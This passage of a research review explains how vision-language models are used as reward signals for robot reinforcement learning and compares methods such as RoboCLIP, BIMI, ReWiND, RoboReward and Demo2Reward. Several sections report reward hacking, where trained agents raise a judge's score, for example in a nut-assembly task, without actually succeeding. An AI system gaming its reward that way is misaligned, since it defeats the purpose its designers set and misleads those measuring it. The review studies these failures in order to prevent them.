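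RoboCLIP is open to the same errors. Its text encoder ignores word order by design, so swapping two steps in a description cannot change the reward. When the demonstration is a video, an attempt that stops just before the end shares most of its frames with a successful one.

False rewards were common in training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received them across large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. In all three games, agents given the raw similarity rewards scored lower than agents trained with PPO alone. They also did worse than agents given DEIR, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations that does not depend on the instructions.

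False negatives, where a success goes unrewarded, should do less harm according to Huang and colleagues' theoretical argument. Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest future reward obtainable from state $s$, and let $h(s)$ be the estimate of it that the extra reward implies. A false positive makes $h(s)$ too high. Using a result by Cheng and colleagues from 2021, they show that the part of an agent's shortfall that comes from the extra reward is at most a constant times

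$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tilde V^*$ is the best obtainable value once the extra reward is included, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how much influence that reward has. The first average follows the best possible policy $\pi^*$, and the second follows the agent's current policy $\pi$. If the estimates are suitably cautious, the second term is never positive and only the first remains. If some estimates are too high, the agent seeks out those states, and visiting them more often makes the second term grow.

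This compares upper limits on the damage, so it does not prove that false positives are worse in every case. The experiments provide stronger evidence. In one part of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Huang and colleagues replaced the learned reward with simulated ones whose errors they could control. An agent with only an exploration bonus reached the exit in every run. It represents the extreme case of false negatives, since it received no reward for following instructions. Adding a perfect instruction reward kept success at 100% and sped up learning. When the reward function also gave small rewards for coming near each target, success fell to 73%. When it rewarded following the instructions in any order, success fell to 17%, because the agent kept walking towards the final door without fetching the key.

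These agents could also earn the game's own reward for success, whereas a RoboCLIP agent has no other reward. If a failed rollout can score higher than every successful one, the policy that maximizes the reward is one that fails, and further training cannot correct it. False negatives also matter more for RoboCLIP, because if an agent gets no reward for closing a drawer, nothing else trains it to do so again.

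Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their long tasks with sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm, and that some credit for partial success can help exploration. Even so, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues found a clear case of reward hacking in Meta-World in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026). They trained a policy on a nut assembly task, using only the output of a vision-language model prompted to detect success as the reward. The reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. The model often signalled success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

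RoboCLIP's failures may also be reward hacking, but this is less certain because Huey and colleagues do not report the similarity scores that their RoboCLIP agents earned. Rising scores without success would indicate reward hacking, while flat scores would mean that the agents had learned little.

### Accurate detectors and stricter rewards

Better accuracy on test data may not prevent the problem. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 80,000 pairs of behaviour and text from Crafter, including pairs deliberately altered to serve as wrong examples. Its precision reached 0.98, meaning that only 2% of the test pairs it classified as matches were wrong, but agents trained with it still performed poorly. X-CLIP, which takes video instead of single images, had a precision of only 0.21, so using video did not solve the problem in these cartoon-like games.

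The researchers attribute this to agents in training producing behaviour unlike the test data. The problem is worse when success is rare. If a detector accepts 98% of successes and 2% of failures, its precision is 98% when the two are equally common. But if an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 rollouts, the detector will give about 21 rewards, and 20 of them will be false. Crafter is imperfect evidence, however, because Huang and colleagues found that the fixed list of instructions also hindered the agent there, since it did not cover what to do when zombies attacked.

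Their remedy, BIMI ("binary mutual information"), pays out less often. It replaces the continuous score with a single reward when the similarity passes a high threshold, which they set using known correct pairs. It then subtracts a penalty for instructions that seem to be fulfilled too often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p(l),\; 0\big).$$

The first term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous policy's rollouts at which the similarity for instruction $l$ reached the threshold. If "climb the ladder" reached it at 40% of steps, the reward for reaching it again would be 0.6 instead of 1.

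The scores below combine the success rates on each game's subtasks. They come from the version that judges single images with CLIP.

| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP similarity and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
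| BIMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 67% over the raw similarity reward in this version, and 22% in the version that judges a stretch of behaviour. Most of the improvement came from Minigrid. In Crafter, BIMI made results worse because the penalty discouraged actions an agent has to repeat, such as drinking water. BIMI alone did not beat DEIR in any of the three games. Combining the two was clearly better than DEIR alone only in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the combination scored about 50% higher.

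BIMI would be difficult to apply to RoboCLIP for two reasons. Setting the threshold requires a collection of known successes, but RoboCLIP's appeal is that it needs only one demonstration. A threshold also works only if successes tend to score higher than failures, and Zhang and colleagues found no such tendency in the text version of RoboCLIP.

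## Other ways to get rewards from vision-language models, 2023 to 2026

BIMI filters a similarity score but still depends on it. Other researchers computed the similarity differently, or replaced it with a model's judgement of the robot's behaviour.

### Similarity from single images

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2024) describes VLM-RM, first released in October 2023, at about the same time as RoboCLIP. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the current image and of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The agent therefore gets feedback on every action, instead of one score for 128 actions as in RoboCLIP, and the magnitudes of the embeddings don't affect the reward.

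Much of an image's embedding reflects things unrelated to the task, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce their influence with goal-baseline regularisation, which uses a second sentence that leaves out the goal ("a humanoid robot"). Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let $p$ be the point closest to $s$ on the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

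$$R = 1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha p+(1-\alpha)s-g\big\|^2 = 1-\tfrac12\Big(\|p-g\|^2+(1-\alpha)^2\|s-p\|^2\Big).$$

The second form holds because $s-p$ is perpendicular to the line. The term $\|p-g\|$ measures how far the image still is from the goal along the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling", and $\|s-p\|$ measures differences unrelated to that direction. With $\alpha=0$, the reward is the ordinary cosine similarity. With $\alpha=0.5$, the unrelated differences count a quarter as much, and with $\alpha=1$ they drop out.

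The main experiment trained a simulated humanoid to take up eight poses, without the regularisation. One of the researchers watched 100 rollouts per pose and counted a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the steps. The robot succeeded in every rollout at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of rollouts at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues used the CLIP reward to choose which version of each policy to evaluate, so they did not need a true reward to decide when to stop training, as RoboCLIP did.

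Success depended heavily on the model and the graphics. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced a policy that knelt, and that policy succeeded every time. Agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels, however, improved smoothly with model size. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

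These results suggest several reasons why VLM-RM could work when CLIP had failed in RoboCLIP's image ablation. A single image shows whether a robot is kneeling, VLM-RM scored every image instead of only the last, and it used a very large CLIP model and a scene adapted to that model. No experiment has separated these factors.

Scores for single images work poorly as rewards for movement. Luo and colleagues added a VLM-RM score, using a smaller CLIP model, to the task reward for a simulated humanoid. The average return for standing rose from 577 to 729 out of 1,000, but the return for running fell from 648 to 15. Running requires the legs to alternate, but a score for single images is highest if the robot holds whichever pose looks most like running.

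### Several cameras and a fading signal

Luo and colleagues designed MVR (multi-view video reward shaping) to deal with movement and with limbs that block the camera's view. MVR films one in every nine rollouts, from one of four directions chosen at random, and ViCLIP scores 64-frame clips against the task description. MVR then trains a function $f$ to score the simulator's states, so that states from better-matching clips tend to score higher. The function gives a reward at every step, even though most rollouts aren't filmed.

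The reward added to the task reward for state $s$ is

$$w\;\underset{s'}{\text{average}}\,\log\sigma\big(f(s)-f(s')\big),$$

where $s'$ comes from the ten best-matching sequences so far, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $w$ is a weight. The result is always negative, so it acts as a penalty that shrinks as the agent's states catch up with the best earlier ones. Luo and colleagues describe it as vanishing, but by this formula a state that merely equals the references still incurs a penalty of about $0.69w$.

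MVR had the best result on five of nine humanoid tasks. Its return for walking was 927, compared with 511 for the same algorithm with only the task reward. On ten Meta-World tasks, its success rate averaged 54%, versus 51% with RoboCLIP's score. Random camera angles beat every fixed angle on two of four tasks, but a camera at 180° was clearly better for running. MVR avoids RoboCLIP's dependence on one viewpoint and one score per rollout, but it doesn't replace the task reward.

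### Following one video in order

Huey and colleagues also learned from one video but compared it with the rollout frame by frame. Earlier methods of this kind used optimal transport, which pairs the frames of two videos so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames, so an agent that goes through the stages of a task backwards can earn the same reward as one that does them in the right order. TemporalOT, a variant, accounts for order but assumes that the agent and the demonstration move at the same speed.

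Huey and colleagues' ORCA (ordered coverage alignment) rewards an agent for covering all of the demonstration's frames in order, at any speed. Let $m_j(t)$ be a number up to 1 for how closely the agent's image at step $t$ matches frame $j$ of the demonstration. The coverage $c_j(t)$ estimates the probability that the agent has covered the first $j$ frames in order by step $t$:

$$c_j(t)=\max\big(c_j(t-1),\; m_j(t)\,c_{j-1}(t)\big).$$

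The first option keeps credit the agent has already earned. The second multiplies the credit for matching frame $j$ now by the credit for all earlier frames. If the demonstration has $n$ frames, the reward at step $t$ is $m_n(t)\,c_{n-1}(t)$, so the agent must keep matching the final frame to keep earning reward.

In an invented example, a demonstration has three frames: the arm reaches a stick, holds it, and pushes a bottle with it. A match counts as 0.9 and a mismatch as 0.1. An agent that follows all three stages earns $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$ at the end. One that pushes the bottle without picking up the stick earns $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.081$.

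The shortcut gives a higher reward if the frames look alike. If an arm near the stick matches the "holding" frame at 0.5, skipping that stage gives 0.405. Something similar happened in Meta-World, where an agent trained only on ORCA pushed the bottle without the stick. Huey and colleagues therefore trained on TemporalOT, which makes the agent spend time on every stage, for the first half of the steps and then switched to ORCA.

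On ten Meta-World tasks with distorted timing, ORCA averaged 0.50 on a scale where 1 equals the expert. TemporalOT, the best frame-matching method, averaged 0.11, and a simple rule that marks each frame as complete once the agent comes close enough scored 0.16. The simple rule also tracks progress through the frames, so much of ORCA's gain seems to come from how it combines partial matches.

ORCA's frame embeddings come from ResNet50, an image network with no text encoder, so the method cannot take a written task. When agents failed, they often copied the general motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper. Huey and colleagues suspect that the image distances reflect the large arm more than the small object. This could also explain why some RoboCLIP policies reached the right object but didn't finish the task.

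### Choosing the better of two images

By 2024, general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-4V and Gemini could answer questions about several images at once. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used these models to replace the human in preference-based reinforcement learning, where a person repeatedly picks the better of two attempts. Jesse Zhang and Erdem Bıyık worked on both RoboCLIP and RL-VLM-F.

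Their program draws two random images from the agent's experience and asks the VLM to describe how well each achieves the written goal. A second query includes that description and asks which image is better. If the VLM finds no difference, the program discards the pair. The remaining answers train a reward model $r$, for which the probability of preferring image 1 to image 0 is

$$P(1 \succ 0)=\frac{e^{r(s_1)}}{e^{r(s_0)}+e^{r(s_1)}}.$$

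Training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the VLM's choices. As the policy improves, the program collects new pairs, updates the reward model, and recalculates the rewards for old experience.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. They report that it substantially outperformed CLIP similarity, the text version of RoboCLIP and a reward model trained on numerical scores from a VLM. The last result suggests that VLMs at the time could compare images more reliably than they could score them.

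Learning from preferences addresses RoboCLIP's most basic weakness, because the training data indicate which of two states is closer to the goal, not whether a video and a text are about the same thing. But adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, so they rank states but don't determine when the task is done. The method also depends on a single image being enough to tell the two states apart.

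### Estimating progress

GVL (generative value learning), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, prompts a VLM to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a video. It shuffles the frames so that the VLM has to use their content. In the original order, the VLM could produce plausible estimates by raising the number with each frame, whatever the robot was doing. GVL was the Gemini-based method whose estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with time in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. It scored 0.32 in their ranking of failures, near-successes and successes, so it tracked progress in successful videos better than it recognised failed ones.

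Zhang and colleagues trained a progress model instead. ReWiND takes the images so far, $o_{1:t}$, and an instruction $z$, and returns a progress estimate $R$. For a successful demonstration of length $T$, the target at step $t$ is $t/T$. For a video of some other task, the target is zero throughout:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2.$$

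A model trained only on this loss would never see an attempt go wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore play a demonstration up to a random frame $i$ and then run it backwards for $k$ frames. If the robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed part looks as if it drops the cup. The targets rise and then fall:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}}=\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],z)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2.$$

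For a ten-frame video rewound by three frames from the sixth, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6, then fall through 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.3. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

ReWiND's rank correlation for failures, near-successes and successes was 0.82. It fell to 0.56 without rewinding and to 0.18 without demonstrations from the simulator where the robot would act. Unlike RoboCLIP, ReWiND can learn a new task without a new demonstration, but it first needs about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 other tasks in the same setting.

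Zhang and colleagues also used those demonstrations to train an initial policy, which then practised new tasks. On eight unseen Meta-World tasks, its average success rate over the middle half of the results was 79%, compared with about 40% for the best competing reward model. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the initial policy already behaved reasonably. On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, while the competing model raised it only from 8% to 10%. Two of the five tasks came from the training set, so the real-world average only partly measures generalisation.

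ReWiND also relied on a person to watch these attempts, judge whether each one succeeded, and give a bonus for success. Zhang and colleagues could not use a fixed threshold on $R$ instead, because the range of $R$ varied between new tasks. The bonus alone does not explain the gains, since agents that received only the bonus in simulation had almost no success.

### General judges of robot videos

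*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a model intended to judge many robots and tasks without further training. Karl Pertsch and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both this paper and the RoboCLIP paper. The model is a version of Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM, fine-tuned on about 45,000 videos with scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Like RoboCLIP, it gives each rollout one score at the end.

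Most public robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues made examples of failure by cutting videos short and by pairing complete videos with instructions the robot had not carried out. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, with partial credit for moving the right object. Without these altered examples, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

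Their benchmark has 2,831 videos of 14 kinds of robot, with scores that people checked. The errors below are average distances from the correct score, so lower is better.

| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

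The general-purpose models here date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Accuracy also varied between robots. RoboReward 8B was off by 1.394 points on videos of one two-armed robot, a large error on a five-point scale.

Lee and colleagues then used the rewards to improve an existing policy on a real arm, with 20 trials per result.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
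|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

This is much stronger evidence of practical use than RoboCLIP's simulated results, although the robot started with a policy trained on many demonstrations.

### Judges that reward failures

Gumbsch and colleagues found that agents trained on scores from either RoboReward or RoboCLIP solved none of four harder Meta-World tasks. In the nut-assembly case, where reward rose without any success, the reward came from Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning. Asking a capable model whether a task is complete therefore does not prevent reward hacking.

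Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the judge's instruction and leaves its weights alone. They cut a few successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation, into clips that end at every possible step, and label each clip by whether the task is complete by then. A second VLM sees examples of the judge's errors and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it increases

$$\text{true negative rate}+0.01\times\text{true positive rate}.$$

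The small weight makes avoiding false rewards far more important than recognising every success, in line with Huang and colleagues' argument. It also means that an instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" scores 1, just short of the maximum of 1.01. Once the search reaches such an instruction, it rarely finds a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search ten times and keep the best result.

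On a task where the arm moves a can, the judge accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and all finished ones when given the original instruction. With the optimised instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of finished ones. These figures come from the same demonstrations that were used to search for the instruction. The unfinished clips all come from successful attempts, so the figures do not cover the unusual failures that an agent may discover.

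Training is a better test, and there the new instructions raised success rates on the Meta-World tasks by up to 40%. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did as well as one trained with a hand-written success check. Some of the instructions were odd. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the judge identified it as red. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction tuned to such quirks may fail if the camera or lighting changes.

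### The October 2026 comparison

In October, *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several trained judges on 12 Meta-World tasks, with policies trained from scratch. The judges were RoboReward; Robometer, which also learns from comparisons between videos; and VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, which estimate progress between two frames. The paper's own method, VLMeg, did best on all 12. Several of the others had fairly high success rates on easy tasks, such as closing a door or drawer, but did much worse on tasks where the arm had to be precise.

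VLMeg uses similarity to decide when to query GPT-5.5. A video generator, adapted with three to five expert videos, produces a video of the task succeeding from the current starting position. If an image in the rollout closely resembles the end of that video, GPT-5.5 receives the best-matching image, the starting image and the generated video's last frame, and outputs only whether the task is complete. The agent also earns a smaller reward at each step for following the generated video.

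The comparison images raised the VLM's accuracy from 42% to 100% on 20 pictures of a faucet task. But when the arm's position differed from the expert's, the VLM recognised only two of ten successes. An agent that turns the faucet differently from the expert may therefore get no reward.

Liu and colleagues conclude that VLMs should detect success instead of estimating progress. Earlier, however, Lee and colleagues found that learned progress scores trained policies faster in simulation than a learned success signal. The results are compatible because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small VLM and improved existing policies, while Liu and colleagues used a much stronger VLM without fine-tuning and trained policies from scratch. The methods compared with VLMeg also lacked its extra reward for following a film, so its lead cannot be credited to success detection alone.

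Removing the VLM from VLMeg left only the reward for resembling the generated video. That reward helped agents explore, but it could be high even when the arm copied the expert's motion without completing the task.
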